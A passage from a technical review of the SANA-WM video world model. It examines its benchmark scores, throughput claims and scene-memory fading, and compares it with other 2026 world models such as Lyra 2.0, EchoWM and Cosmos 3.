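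Small rooms also make the test easier by limiting how far the camera can travel. With a limit of 1.8 metres for the whole minute, a path out and back never gets more than 0.9 metres from its start, and anything within half a metre counts as a return. In such rooms, the test mostly involves the camera turning away and then back.

The loss of imaging quality is an even narrower measure, because it reflects only noise, blur and bad exposure. A video that turned one street into another equally sharp street would show almost no loss.

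### Bidirectional against autoregressive

The bidirectional variant has the most accurate camera control in the paper, but it isn't in the main comparison. The table below compares it with the AR variant, both without the refiner.

| Measure | Bidirectional | AR |
| - | - | - |
| Rotation error | 3.11° / 3.17° | 7.59° / 10.02° |
| Translation error | 1.08 / 1.08 | 1.59 / 1.66 |
| VBench overall | 79.39 / 80.18 | 79.29 / 79.60 |
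| Revisit PSNR | 13.74 / 13.78 | 14.16 / 14.10 |
| Revisit SSIM | 0.346 / 0.342 | 0.333 / 0.327 |
| Revisit LPIPS | 0.425 / 0.432 | 0.458 / 0.469 |

On hard paths, rotation error rises by only 0.06 degrees for the bidirectional variant, but by 2.4 degrees for the AR variant. This suggests that the camera branches can handle the difficult turns and that most of the AR variant's error comes from generating in sequence. The revisit scores don't settle which variant has the better memory, because the AR variant does better on PSNR and the bidirectional one does better on SSIM and LPIPS.

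Leaving the bidirectional variant out of the main table kept the comparison fair, because the other models also had to generate video without access to the end of the path. But running the published benchmark command won't reproduce the paper's main scores, because it uses the bidirectional variant with the refiner, a combination the paper doesn't score. The guide gives overall VBench scores of 79.55 and 81.10 as examples. They match no entry in the paper, so they may be this combination's results on simple and hard paths. If so, it scores slightly below the refined AR variant on picture quality.

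### What "36×" compares

The abstract's claim of 36 times higher throughput compares refined SANA-WM with LingBot-World. On eight H100s, SANA-WM finishes 22.0 one-minute clips an hour and LingBot-World 0.6. The ratio is 36.7, but the 0.6 is rounded from a value between 0.55 and 0.65, so the true ratio could be from 34 to 40.

LingBot-World was the slowest model in the comparison. Infinite-World was the fastest after SANA-WM, at 5.9 clips an hour. SANA-WM was 3.7 times as fast, a figure that Zhu and colleagues also give. LingBot-World and Infinite-World both ran at 480p, while SANA-WM ran at 720p and so produced more than twice as many pixels per frame. Matrix-Game 3.0 was the only other model that ran at 720p, and SANA-WM's throughput was seven times as high.

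Higher throughput also doesn't necessarily mean a shorter wait for each clip. SANA-WM makes each clip on one GPU, so the eight GPUs work on eight clips at once, whereas three of the other models need all eight GPUs for a single clip.

| Model | GPUs per clip | Clips an hour on eight H100s | Time until one clip is ready | Peak memory |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Infinite-World | 1 | 5.9 | 81 min | 53.5 GB |
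| LingBot-World | 8 | 0.6 | 100 min | 454.1 GB |
| HY-WorldPlay | 8 | 1.1 | 55 min | 215.5 GB |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 8 | 3.1 | 19 min | 106.2 GB |
| SANA-WM (AR) | 1 | 24.1 | 20 min | 51.1 GB |
| SANA-WM (AR), refined | 1 | 22.0 | 22 min | 74.7 GB |

Refined SANA-WM produces 22.0 clips an hour on eight GPUs, or 2.75 per GPU, so each clip takes about 22 minutes. Someone with eight H100s who wants a single clip would get it about 4.6 times sooner from SANA-WM than from LingBot-World, and slightly sooner still from Matrix-Game 3.0. SANA-WM's 36-fold throughput advantage over LingBot-World applies to someone who needs hundreds of clips, for example to generate training scenes. For someone with only one GPU, the choice in this table is between SANA-WM and Infinite-World.

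The paper's chart of single-GPU times can't serve as a check on these ratios, because the team scaled its bars "for readability".

All of these speeds are for the slow, undistilled versions, which makes the comparison consistent but leaves out the faster modes that people would use for live control. *WBench* (2026), another test of interactive world models, describes LingBot-World as designed for sub-second latency at 8 frames a second. Readers therefore can't use the 36-fold figure to predict how SANA-WM's streaming variant would compare with LingBot-World in a live session.

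### What takes 34 seconds

The 34-second figure, for the four-bit streaming variant on an RTX 5090, covers only denoising. It excludes the time the VAE needs to turn the latent frames into pictures, and any time spent on refinement. The abstract says "denoise", but the introduction says the variant "brings 1-minute video generation to 34s", which readers could easily take to mean the whole process.

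The tables above don't include that variant, and the paper gives no camera or picture scores for it. The rotation error of 4.50 degrees was measured on a system that takes 60 steps, uses the refiner and needs about 22 minutes on an H100.

### How fair the comparison is

Several design choices help make the comparison fair. Every model received the same starting images, prompts and camera paths, and Zhu and colleagues converted each path into the type of control that model was built for. They also took the starting images from an outside generator rather than their own demos. *ReWorld* (2026), which presents a competing world model, instead took 40 starting images from the official repositories of the six models it compared with its own, so that none had an advantage.

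However, testing each model with its native controls doesn't make the task equal. Matrix-Game 3.0 takes keyboard commands, according to Zhang and colleagues in *EchoWM*. Translating a smooth curve into key presses loses some detail, so part of that model's error may come from the translation. LingBot-World accepts continuous paths, so its higher rotation error is better evidence of a real difference.

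The largest concern is that Pi3X supplied much of the depth and scale information for SANA-WM's training data and is also used in the tests, where it scales the camera paths to each scene and measures the camera's movement in the finished videos. Two of SANA-WM's authors, Haoyi Zhu and Tong He, also helped develop π³, the method behind Pi3X.

If Pi3X measured every turn as 5% smaller than it was, and SANA-WM had learned from labels with the same error, SANA-WM would turn 100 degrees when asked for 95. Pi3X would measure the turn as 95 degrees, and SANA-WM would get a perfect score. A competitor that turned exactly 95 degrees would be measured at about 90, an error of nearly 5 degrees, which is more than refined SANA-WM's average error on simple paths.

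The actual bias is probably smaller, because for most training clips Pi3X helped estimate depth while ViPE used optical flow to work out how the camera turned. Other clips came with their own camera paths. Settling the question would require a second measuring tool. *MemoBench* (2026), for example, recovers camera paths with a model called MapAnything, which it checks on synthetic video.

Fitting the recovered path to the requested one also hides errors in distance. If a user asks for four metres forward and the camera moves only two, the fit doubles the recovered path and the error disappears. This is reasonable when the models being compared use different units, and *ReWorld* does the same for that reason. But control in metres is one of SANA-WM's selling points, and neither this test nor the paper's five-second camera test measures whether "w-80" moves the camera four metres.

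The fit also works poorly when the camera hardly changes position. If the camera only turns on the spot, there is no path to align, which is why every path in *ReWorld* includes forward movement. A straight route out and back is a milder case, because rotating the recovered path around its own line doesn't change any of the positions. Some of the measured rotation error on such paths could therefore come from the fit.

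Chance also affects the results. Zhu and colleagues generated one video per scene and path, and they report averages without error bars. Errors can vary a lot between clips. In *MemoBench*, LingBot-World's rotation error over 159 synthetic clips was 20.7 degrees, plus or minus 24.1. If 24.1 is the standard deviation and the spread on SANA-WM-Bench is similar, an average over 80 clips would have a standard error of 24.1/√80, or about 2.7 degrees.

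SANA-WM's 10.7-degree lead over LingBot-World on hard paths is too large to be explained by this variation. Its six-degree lead on simple paths is less certain by the same standard, though easier paths probably produce less variation. Differences of a tenth of a decibel in PSNR are far too small to rank two models.

Other researchers can repeat only part of the comparison. Efficient-Large-Model's *SANA-WM-Bench* contains the images and both sets of camera paths under a licence that allows reuse with attribution, and teams such as Zhang and colleagues have since tested their own models on it. The release leaves out the control inputs for the other four models and all the generated videos, and the guide gives only placeholder file paths for the scoring scripts. An outside group can produce new SANA-WM videos from the same inputs, but to check LingBot-World's result of 10.47 degrees, it would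 have to convert the camera paths into control inputs again and find or rebuild the scoring code.

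## What independent tests found about scene memory

NVIDIA's paper gives no quality scores for the streaming variant, but two outside groups have run it on SANA-WM-Bench. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested the four-step checkpoint while developing *HLA-WM*, an add-on meant to improve its memory. Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own model in *EchoWM*. Both groups got much worse results than NVIDIA's paper reports for the undistilled AR variant. In each cell below, the first number is for simple paths and the second for hard ones.

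| Variant | Refiner | Tested by | Rotation error | Revisit PSNR | Revisit LPIPS |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| AR, 60 steps | None | Zhu and colleagues | 7.59° / 10.02° | 14.16 / 14.10 | 0.458 / 0.469 |
| AR, 60 steps | Whole clip | Zhu and colleagues | 4.50° / 8.34° | 14.46 / 14.80 | 0.479 / 0.458 |
| Streaming | None | Chen, Chen and colleagues | 19.70° / 20.38° | 9.18 / 9.37 | 0.633 / 0.604 |
| Streaming | None | Zhang and colleagues | 15.36° / 18.72° | 9.19 / 9.26 | 0.632 / 0.608 |
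| Streaming | Chunk-wise | Chen, Chen and colleagues | 20.93° / 25.63° | 14.44 / 14.12 | 0.574 / 0.562 |
| Streaming | Chunk-wise | Zhang and colleagues | 17.88° / 23.79° | 14.41 / 13.89 | 0.575 / 0.570 |
| Streaming | Whole clip | Chen, Chen and colleagues | 11.38° / 13.17° | 13.04 / 13.05 | 0.579 / 0.547 |

The two groups' PSNR figures agree to within a quarter of a decibel, and their rotation errors differ by two to four degrees. Neither group, therefore, is likely to have set the model up incorrectly, although any fault in NVIDIA's released code would affect both groups' results.

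On an H200, a 1.5-second chunk takes 1.1 seconds to generate without the refiner and 2.9 seconds with chunk-wise refinement. Only the unrefined version is fast enough for live use, and its revisit PSNR is about 9 decibels.

### Where the gap comes from

Nobody has published a test that changes one thing at a time between the AR and streaming variants. The streaming variant takes four steps instead of 60 and runs without guidance. Chen, Chen and colleagues also used a causal VAE, which decodes each chunk without access to later ones. The softmax blocks may also have had a different amount of history, because the streaming software can limit their cache.

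Lost memory probably explains little of the drop in PSNR. A score of 9.18 decibels means that pixels typically differ by 35% of the full range between the two visits. Chunk-wise refinement reduces the difference to 19% and raises the score to 14.44, matching the refined AR variant on simple paths. This refiner works only from the starting image and the last few seconds of video, so it can't restore a place that the generator has failed to retain. Most of the five-decibel gain must come from correcting problems it can fix locally, such as contrast or colours that drift over the minute.

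The other two measures don't recover in the same way. LPIPS stays near 0.57, compared with 0.48 or less for the refined AR variant, and the rotation error gets slightly worse. Camera errors of this size also directly worsen the revisit scores, because the benchmark may be comparing two different views.

The rotation errors are largest indoors. Without the refiner, Chen, Chen and colleagues measured 38.7 degrees on simple indoor paths and 36.5 on hard ones, compared with 11 to 17 degrees in the other three kinds of scene. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which is less reliable when the camera covers little ground. Revisit PSNR indoors is about average.

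### How old scenes fade from the recurrent memory

Chen, Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to GDN. The transitions that keep its recurrent state stable also act on content unrelated to the new frame. If the camera leaves a library, goes down a street and comes back, every frame of the street can weaken what the state holds about the library.

They measured this on a benchmark path that makes a large loop. The camera views a place in chunk 3 and returns to nearly the same view in chunk 35, 48 seconds later. They multiplied the transitions of chunks 4 through 35 and took the average size of the result, which was 0.0416. This means about 4% of the memory's original strength was left when the camera returned.

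As a simplified example, suppose that every chunk shrinks old content by the same factor. To reach 0.0416 after 32 chunks, that factor must be about 0.905. Content with an initial strength of 1 would then fade like this:

| Chunks later | Seconds later | Strength left |
| - | - | - |
| 7 | 10.5 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 48 | 0.04 |

When the network processes the street, it has no information about whether the user will turn back to the library, so its gates can't reliably retain the content that will be needed.

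The network might still read a faint trace of an old value and amplify it if nothing else in the state has a similar key. The 0.0416 is also an average over all directions in the matrix, measured on one path that the authors picked as representative. But they found that revisit SSIM drops as the time between visits grows, which is what fading would produce.

### Rebuilding the state from selected chunks

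HLA-WM changes how the program uses the memory and leaves the trained weights alone. It works in four steps:

1. After each chunk, the program stores two matrices, C and H, for every head. C describes what the chunk does to older content, and H is the content it adds. They are the same kind of summary that lets two GPUs share a clip during training.
2. The program then compares the next chunk's camera views with those of every earlier chunk. It spreads a grid of 49 points over each view, at three depths around the scene's median depth. The overlap score is the share of one chunk's points that fall inside the other's views, averaged over both directions.
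3. It selects the first chunk, the latest chunk and the remaining chunk with the highest overlap. If the camera's direction of travel changes by at least 25 degrees within the new chunk, it keeps the latest three chunks instead of one.
4. It combines the selected summaries in their original order to form a new state. The softmax blocks also receive only the stored keys and values of the selected chunks.

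For chunk 35 in the example, the program might select chunks 0, 3 and 34. Starting from an empty state, it computes

S = (H₀C₃ + H₃)C₃₄ + H₃₄

The content of chunk 3 now goes through only two transitions, those of chunks 34 and 35. At the earlier factor of 0.905 per transition, 82% of it remains instead of 4%.

The summaries need more memory as the clip gets longer, from 2.15 GiB for one minute to about 21 GiB for ten, while GDN's own state does not grow. They reduce speed by at most 1.6%.

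Without the refiner, HLA-WM raises revisit PSNR by 0.73 decibels on simple paths and 0.74 on hard ones. It cuts the rotation error by 31% on simple paths, to 13.6 degrees, and by 26% on hard ones, to 15.1. Refinement reduces the benefit:

| Refiner | Gain in revisit PSNR | Cut in rotation error |
| - | - | - |
| None | 0.73 / 0.74 dB | 31% / 26% |
| Chunk-wise | 0.38 / 0.35 dB | 3% / 14% |
| Whole clip | 0.52 / 0.46 dB | 22% / 20% |

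The improvement extends beyond NVIDIA's scenes. On the 547 samples of MBench-A, a separate memory benchmark, PSNR without the refiner rose from 10.17 to 11.01. On the hard paths of SANA-WM-Bench, the gains are generally larger when more time has passed between the two visits, but LPIPS gets slightly worse for visits less than ten seconds apart.

### How much the fading explains

One of the authors' ablations, tests that remove a single part of the method, supports their diagnosis well. They selected which chunks contributed content as before, but let every chunk's transition act on that content. On hard paths, PSNR fell from 10.11 to 9.61. Restoring the irrelevant transitions removed about two thirds of the gain over the original model's 9.37.

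The camera errors have a different main cause. When Chen, Chen and colleagues applied the selection only to the GDN state, the rotation error on hard paths fell only slightly, from 20.4 to 20.1 degrees. When they applied it only to the softmax cache, the error fell to 13.4 degrees, lower than with the full method. The softmax blocks evidently follow the path better with fewer old frames. Old frames may carry errors into new ones, or the distilled model may never have learned to use such a long history.

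The authors call the GDN state the primary source of the memory improvement. Their results support this on hard paths and on MBench-A. But on simple paths without the refiner, changing only the softmax cache gave slightly better results on all three revisit measures than changing only the GDN state.

Choosing chunks by camera overlap also matters less than one might expect. In a comparison on hard paths, each method used about six chunks:

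| Chunks used | Revisit PSNR | Rotation error |
| - | - | - |
| Most recent | 9.29 | 27.69° |
| Random | 9.70 | 14.19° |
| Evenly spaced | 9.91 | 12.33° |
| First, recent and overlapping | 10.00 | 12.28° |

Evenly spaced chunks do almost as well as chunks selected by camera overlap. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that six chunks spread over a minute cover much of the scene. If so, selecting by overlap should help more in longer clips, where evenly spaced chunks would leave larger gaps.

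The overlap score doesn't account for walls, so two cameras on opposite sides of a wall can appear to share a view, and the program may then retrieve the wrong room. HLA-WM also leaves the camera branch's recurrent state unchanged. The authors expect that training the model with this kind of retrieval would improve it further, because the current network was never trained on a state assembled from selected chunks.

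### New and copied numbers in *EchoWM*

Zhang and colleagues include two tables of one-minute results, but only one has new measurements of SANA-WM. The other, which covers undistilled models, repeats the SANA-WM paper's scores for the unrefined AR variant to the last digit, along with its scores for the other four models, so it doesn't confirm them.

That table leaves out the refined version of SANA-WM, and including it changes the comparison on hard paths. Refined SANA-WM has a rotation error of 8.34 degrees and a revisit PSNR of 14.80 decibels on those paths, compared with 12.05 degrees and 14.58 decibels for EchoWM. On simple paths, EchoWM does better than both versions of SANA-WM, with a rotation error of 3.22 degrees and a revisit PSNR of 15.10 decibels.

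The other table compares streaming models, and its SANA-WM results are new. EchoWM-Flash, the four-step version of EchoWM, has a rotation error of 5.0 degrees on simple paths and 14.2 on hard ones, compared with 17.9 and 23.8 for streaming SANA-WM with chunk-wise refinement. Both models score 14.41 on revisit PSNR for simple paths, but EchoWM-Flash has a better LPIPS score, 0.480 against 0.575. The EchoWM team has an interest in its own model, but there's no sign that it handicapped SANA-WM, since *HLA-WM* reports even higher rotation errors for SANA-WM.

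Streaming SANA-WM with the chunk-wise refiner shows no loss of imaging quality over the minute, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its average imaging quality over the whole clip is lower than EchoWM-Flash's. A video of consistently mediocre quality still scores well for stability.

They also measured the first 241 frames of each path, about 15 seconds. SANA-WM had the lowest rotation error of six models, 0.49 degrees on simple paths and 1.25 on hard ones, which shows that it can follow even a hard path very closely for that long. The table doesn't identify the variant tested, so these figures can't show how fast the streaming variant goes off course.

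### Longer paths and a different measuring tool

In *WorldCrafter*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the full-step model with a refiner, so distillation can't explain their results. They paired each of 145 images with five camera paths, producing 725 videos per method. SANA-WM's rotation error was 23.5 degrees and its revisit PSNR was 13.14 decibels. Both of these new measurements are worse than any Zhu and colleagues report for SANA-WM.

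The paths last from 33 to 103 seconds, and some are 70% longer than the clips SANA-WM trained on. More than half of the images centre on a moving subject. The team recovered the camera's movement with VGGT-Ω instead of Pi3X, which had helped label SANA-WM's training data.

The rival model HY-WorldPlay allows a rough comparison because both teams tested its undistilled version. Its rotation error was 34.1 degrees in this test and 35.5 on NVIDIA's hard paths. But SANA-WM's error in this test was almost three times the 8.34 degrees that Zhu and colleagues report for the refined AR variant. Pi3X favouring SANA-WM could explain this pattern, but so could SANA-WM performing worse on long paths or moving subjects.

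Yu and colleagues built both the benchmark and the model that scored best on it. Their undistilled model reached a PSNR of 18.0 decibels and a rotation error of 13.5 degrees. Among the eight models from other groups, SANA-WM ranked second on PSNR and fourth on LPIPS and rotation error, so its memory was competitive with most of the others on this difficult test.

### Objects that change while out of view

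Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *WorldMemBench*, tested the streaming variant with a refiner on 30-second clips. In most of their camera paths, the camera stayed in place and turned away and back two or three times. They scored people, objects and surroundings separately, always comparing them with the beginning of the clip. An object that the software couldn't find when the camera returned got a zero for that visit.

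SANA-WM scored lowest of nine models on the appearance and shape of objects, and on how closely the whole view resembled the starting image. Its object-appearance score was 0.328, compared with 0.879 for HY-WorldPlay, the best model. SANA-WM did better on layout, ranking fifth on both the relative depth of things in the scene and a 3D reconstruction of the scene. For example, a room might keep roughly the same shape while the wardrobe in it changes or disappears.

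Poor camera control doesn't seem to be the main reason SANA-WM preserved objects less well than some competitors. It had the third-lowest rotation error in this test, and several models with less accurate turns preserved objects better. Several researchers worked on both the benchmark and LingBot-World v2, a competing model, but that model didn't lead on any of the memory scores.

Zhou and colleagues also tested events that should continue while the camera is turned away. SANA-WM visibly started the event in 35 of 60 clips, and in those it met 71% of the conditions on a checklist of what should happen next. HY-WorldPlay started only 19, despite its excellent memory for static scenes. A model can do well on static scenes by keeping everything still, but that prevents it from showing an event.

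A separate experiment in *WorldMemBench* supports the idea behind HLA-WM. It tested LingBot-World v2 with either a window of recent frames or a mix of recent frames and older ones with overlapping views, within the same memory budget. The mix did better on all eleven quality and memory measures, including object appearance, where the score rose from 0.426 to 0.531.

### The starting image and what comes after it

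The streaming variant can keep the starting image in its softmax cache for the whole clip, but not the places it generates later, so a benchmark needs to test memory of the two separately.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Orbia*, test scene memory on 720 camera paths. They measure how well a model preserves what the starting image shows and, separately, what the model itself first generated along the way. They tested the streaming variant of SANA-WM with a refiner, which ranked 10th of 19 world models at preserving the starting image and 13th at preserving generated content. The difference in rank is small, but it is in the direction the design would suggest.

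SANA-WM ranked 11th overall and 16th on 3D self-consistency, which measures whether different views fit together as a single scene. The teams behind *Orbia* and SolarWM-H3, the top model overall, share members. *WorldCrafter*'s supplement repeats the same scores, so the SANA-WM entry there isn't another independent test.

On paths that go forward and come back, the average score across world models for preserving generated content fell from 66 on 22-second clips to 41 on minute-long ones. Across all the paths, the median time between two visits to the same place was 8.5 seconds in the short clips and 29.5 seconds in the long ones. At the fading rate from the earlier example, SANA-WM's recurrent state would retain 57% of a scene after the shorter gap and 14% after the longer one.

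Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that SANA-WM has no explicit 3D scene memory and that its long videos can drift. Adding such a memory might reduce the drift, and three of the five best world models in *Orbia* use stored or estimated geometry. But SolarWM-H3, which doesn't, scored highest of all 19 models for preserving generated content.

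## Choosing between SANA-WM and other world models

SANA-WM suits someone who has one picture, knows where the camera should go and wants the video cheaply. It is a weaker choice if the camera has to return to places the model made up, and nothing in the scene can respond to the user. Several models from 2026 do these things better, but each has its own drawbacks.

The table compares the main options. Most figures for Lyra 2.0, DreamX-World, EchoWM and the earlier Cosmos 3 come from *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with clips of one to three minutes. The times for those four are averages per clip and aren't comparable with SANA-WM's, which are for one-minute clips without the refiner.

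| Model | Size | Length | Picture | Speed | Controls | Access |
| - | - | - | - | - | - | - |
| SANA-WM (May 2026) | 2.6B, plus 17B refiner | 1 min | 720p, 16 fps | 16 min bidirectional (H100), 43 s streaming (H200) | Camera | Open weights |
| Lyra 2.0 (April 2026) | 14B | 1–3 min in tests | 480p, 16 fps | 107 min | Camera | Open weights and code |
| DreamX-World (June 2026) | 5B | 1–3 min in tests | 720p, 16 fps | 13 min | Camera | Open weights |
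| EchoWM (August 2026) | 19B | 1–3 min in tests | 720p, 24 fps, with sound | 19 min | Camera | Open weights and code |
| Cosmos 3 simulation models (November 2026) | 16B | – | 480p, 16 fps (earlier version) | 25 min (earlier version) | Robot joints or a physics simulator | Open weights |
| Atlas (September 2026) | – | Up to 1 min | 1440p | – | Camera, one or more images | Early access on request |
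| GWM Worlds 2 (September 2026) | – | No preset limit | 720p, 24 fps, with sound | Real time | Camera and text commands | Research preview |

### One picture and a camera path

SANA-WM works best when the camera keeps moving into new areas, where its weak memory matters little, as in a fly-through of a concept painting or an establishing shot for a film. The bidirectional checkpoint also follows the camera path closely, with an average rotation error of about three degrees over a minute in NVIDIA's tests. The nearest open alternative is DreamX-World, which has 5 billion parameters and the same frame size and frame rate.

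EchoWM's four-step version looks like a better choice than streaming SANA-WM for steering the camera live, since it followed the camera path much more closely in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who built EchoWM.

Zhu and colleagues propose drafting many camera paths and refining only the promising ones. How much time this saves depends on the variant. Suppose a user wants to try 20 one-minute paths and keep three. With the 60-step AR variant on an H100, each draft takes 20 minutes and refinement adds about two more, so refining three clips instead of all 20 cuts the total from 7.3 hours to 6.7. The main benefit is that drafts need 51 GB of GPU memory instead of 75.

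The streaming variant makes the search much faster. At the H200 speeds that Chen, Chen and colleagues measured, 20 drafts take 14 minutes, and refining three of them takes another four. Refining all 20 would bring the total to 42 minutes. But streaming clips stray from the path even after refinement, so a user who needs accuracy can use them only to rule out bad paths and then run the three best on the bidirectional checkpoint, which adds about 48 minutes on an H100. The two checkpoints generate different scenery, so a path that gives a bad draft may still work on the bidirectional one.

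### Returning to the same place

Lyra 2.0, another NVIDIA model, keeps a 3D record of what it has generated. After each stretch of video, it converts the new frames into a cloud of points in space. Before generating the next stretch, it finds the earlier frames that show the most of the upcoming view and matches points in them to points in the frames it is about to generate. The video model receives this information through attention.

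*Lyra 2.0* (Shen, Bahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometry only to find and align old frames, and the video model generates the picture. Errors in the point cloud therefore don't appear directly in the picture. Lyra 2.0 also doesn't have to keep old views in a recurrent state, which in SANA-WM's GDN blocks fades with every new frame.

This doesn't prevent all drift. Wang and colleagues had Google's Gemini label the faults in 100 Lyra 2.0 videos from their benchmark. Gemini labeled 55% of them as drifting in scene appearance and 56% as declining in picture quality. Lyra 2.0 is also slow, taking 107 minutes per clip in that test, but its team has released a four-step add-on that should make it much faster.

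Lyra 2.0 can also convert its video into a 3D scene, as Gaussian splats or a mesh. An ordinary graphics program then draws the scene, so a building can't change while the camera is elsewhere. Shen and colleagues load one such scene into the robot simulator Isaac Sim, where a robot drives through it. For a game level or a virtual set, a 3D scene is more useful than a video that must be regenerated for every new camera path.

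SANA-WM has no such export, but users can try to reconstruct a scene from its video. Zhu and colleagues did this with Pi3X for three benchmark clips and got recognisable 3D structures. They present these as examples and don't measure how accurate the geometry is.

### Robots and cars

A robot developer usually needs to predict what happens when an arm closes on a cup or a car brakes, and SANA-WM has no input for either action. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 family is a better starting point because its training data includes actions by humans and robots, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). The family can generate both video and action data, such as joint angles and gripper positions. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) dates the first release to 31 May and lists robots, vehicles and factories among the family's uses.

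On 5 November, NVIDIA added four open models, which Joshi (2026) announced in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*. O’Shei (2026) describes two of them in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*:

- Sim-Transfer leaves the physics to a conventional simulator. The simulator works out where the gripper touches the cup, and the network turns that into a realistic camera picture.
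- Sim-Bimanual has no simulator behind it. It predicts the next frames directly from 59 joint values.

Sim-Transfer resembles the arrangement hackinthebochs imagined on Hacker News. O'Shei considers it much more reliable for testing a robot's control program than direct prediction, in which small physical errors can build up until a grip dissolves into visual noise. That seems right for tasks that depend on contact, as long as the simulator models the contact well.

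A third model, Transfer-Auto, is for multi-camera driving scenes, as Alkan (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Cosmos 3 otonom testleri değiştiriyor*. Alkan adds that developers still have to check how well the generated scenarios match physical reality. O’Shei thinks the real test is whether control programs trained on this video work on actual machines.

Zhu and colleagues suggest SANA-WM for robotics research too, but their paper contains no experiment with a robot or a vehicle. The model might supply varied street scenes for testing whether a vision system recognises what is in them. The requested camera path would be a poor training label because the camera in the video can deviate from it by several degrees. Commercial users also need to consider the LTX-2 licence, which restricts training other models on the output.

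### Sound and events

SANA-WM's videos are silent. EchoWM generates ambient sound, music and speech together with the picture, and it accepts a camera path much as SANA-WM does. In a third-person scene, the path moves both the character and the camera that follows it.

Wang and colleagues found that footstep sounds roughly matched the walking but that other sounds were less well timed. Later parts of some clips from EchoWM or the closed model HappyOyster contained noise and repeated synthetic patterns.

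EchoWM users can describe events in the prompt, but they can't choose when those events happen because the description applies to the whole clip. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a system better suited to timed events. Each command is a line of text with a start and an end time, addressed to a character or to the scene. A user can have one character answer a question while a dust storm rolls in, and move the camera at the same time. A separate description specifies what should persist, including the layout, the characters and rules such as gravity.

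GWM Worlds 2 responds live at 24 frames a second, but it is only a research preview, and Runway's claims about it haven't been tested on LongWM-Bench. A team that needs to run or modify a model on its own hardware is better off with EchoWM.

### Higher resolution or several pictures

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that generates up to a minute of video at 1440p. In widescreen, each frame has about four times as many pixels as one from SANA-WM.

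The number of input images may matter more than the resolution. SANA-WM starts from one picture and has to generate everything outside it. Atlas accepts from one image to more than a hundred, each with a position in 3D space, so someone filming a house could supply a picture of every room as a reference. In World Labs' example, Atlas has to generate the buildings around a garden when given only one photo, but three photos are enough to show the whole property accurately.

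Like Lyra 2.0, Atlas can produce explicit 3D output. People have to request early access, and it wasn't among the models in LongWM-Bench either, so for now the only evidence of its quality is the company's own account.

### No model leads on every measure

LongWM-Bench, published in November 2026, has 300 tasks that last 60 to 180 seconds. Half test long sequences of camera commands, and the other half test returns to earlier places. Wang and colleagues tested 12 models on it, but not SANA-WM. All the scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

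| Model | Revisit | Physics | Ongoing events | Movement | Rotation |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Lyra 2.0 | 79.81 | 36.62 | 12.86 | 69.03 | 95.88 |
| DreamX-World | 68.92 | 46.11 | 35.70 | 94.26 | 90.32 |
| EchoWM | 56.80 | 36.59 | 17.96 | 84.49 | 92.89 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 39.41 | 8.15 | 0.93 | 81.76 | 95.55 |
| Cosmos 3 (earlier version) | 79.27 | 36.30 | 10.56 | 42.49 | 23.64 |

The revisit score compares the view on each return with the first view of the same place, and gives later returns more weight. For physics and ongoing events, Gemini checks the video against a list of questions written for that scene, which might include whether boulders rest on the ground or whether a waterfall keeps flowing. The last two columns give the share of commands after which the camera moved or turned in the right direction.

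Lyra 2.0 has the best revisit and rotation scores, but its physics score is well below DreamX-World's. Matrix-Game 3.0's rotation score is almost as high, but its physics score is very low. DreamX-World has the top scores for movement and ongoing events and ranks no lower than fifth in any column, so it is a sensible first choice for someone who needs good all-round performance. Its 35.70 for ongoing events is still low, so none of the 12 models is a safe choice for a scene that has to keep changing by itself.

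Cosmos 3's results need more careful interpretation. The interface that Wang and colleagues used couldn't tilt the camera, and it replaced turns on the spot with turns while moving forward, which meant many commands were bound to fail. The high revisit score may also be misleading, because Cosmos 3 had the least motion of the 12 models, and a camera that barely moves will end with much the same view it started with. The tests used the earlier Cosmos 3, so they don't show how the November simulation models perform.

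Lyra 2.0's revisit result is better supported. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison for four models, using only moments when the camera had actually left a place and returned to roughly the same spot. Lyra 2.0 still ranked first, ahead of EchoWM.

The control scores are a weak measure of how precisely a model follows a path. A turn counts as correct if it goes the right way and covers at least four degrees, even if the command called for far more. Movement can be up to 60 degrees off and still count. That is why Matrix-Game 3.0 can score 95.55 for rotation here yet have an average error of 13 to 19 degrees in NVIDIA's tests. The error in degrees is the better guide for a planned camera move, and SANA-WM does well on it.

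Most users can choose best by deciding which failure would ruin their clip and ruling out the models prone to it. A virtual tour fails if rooms change between visits. Such changes needn't ruin a single drone shot, but a badly bent camera path would. It also helps to try two candidates on a few of the user's own images, since rankings on some measures vary with the type of scene.

### When a clip looks like evidence

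Zhu and colleagues warn that viewers may mistake SANA-WM's videos for real footage if nobody tells them where the videos came from. The mistake is easier to make when the starting image is a real photo. For example, if a video starts at a real street corner and the camera moves around the block, the buildings it shows along the way may not exist.

Engineers could also mistake a clip for a faithful prediction in robotics, driving or physical planning. Suppose a team gives SANA-WM a photo of a junction and asks for a video that goes round the corner. A clear road in the video would reflect what streets in the training footage tend to look like. The model has no information about a lorry parked just out of view, and generating more clips wouldn't provide it.

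People tend to trust a simulator that responds correctly to every command, which makes such mistakes more likely. Matrix-Game 3.0's scores for rotation and physics show how much a model's camera control and physical accuracy can differ. Neither NVIDIA's benchmark nor LongWM-Bench tests SANA-WM's physics.

Zhu and colleagues advise users to:

- record where the data came from, how they generated the video, what it is for and how the model is known to fail
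- keep watermarks and other marks of origin where these exist
- never present generated video as evidence of real events
- check any decision based on it against real data, with safety tests designed for the task.

The record should include the starting image, prompt, camera path, random seed and checkpoint, and whether the refiner was on. The checkpoint is especially important because SANA-WM's variants differ so much in accuracy. A visible label on the video is safer than a watermark, which viewers may never check.
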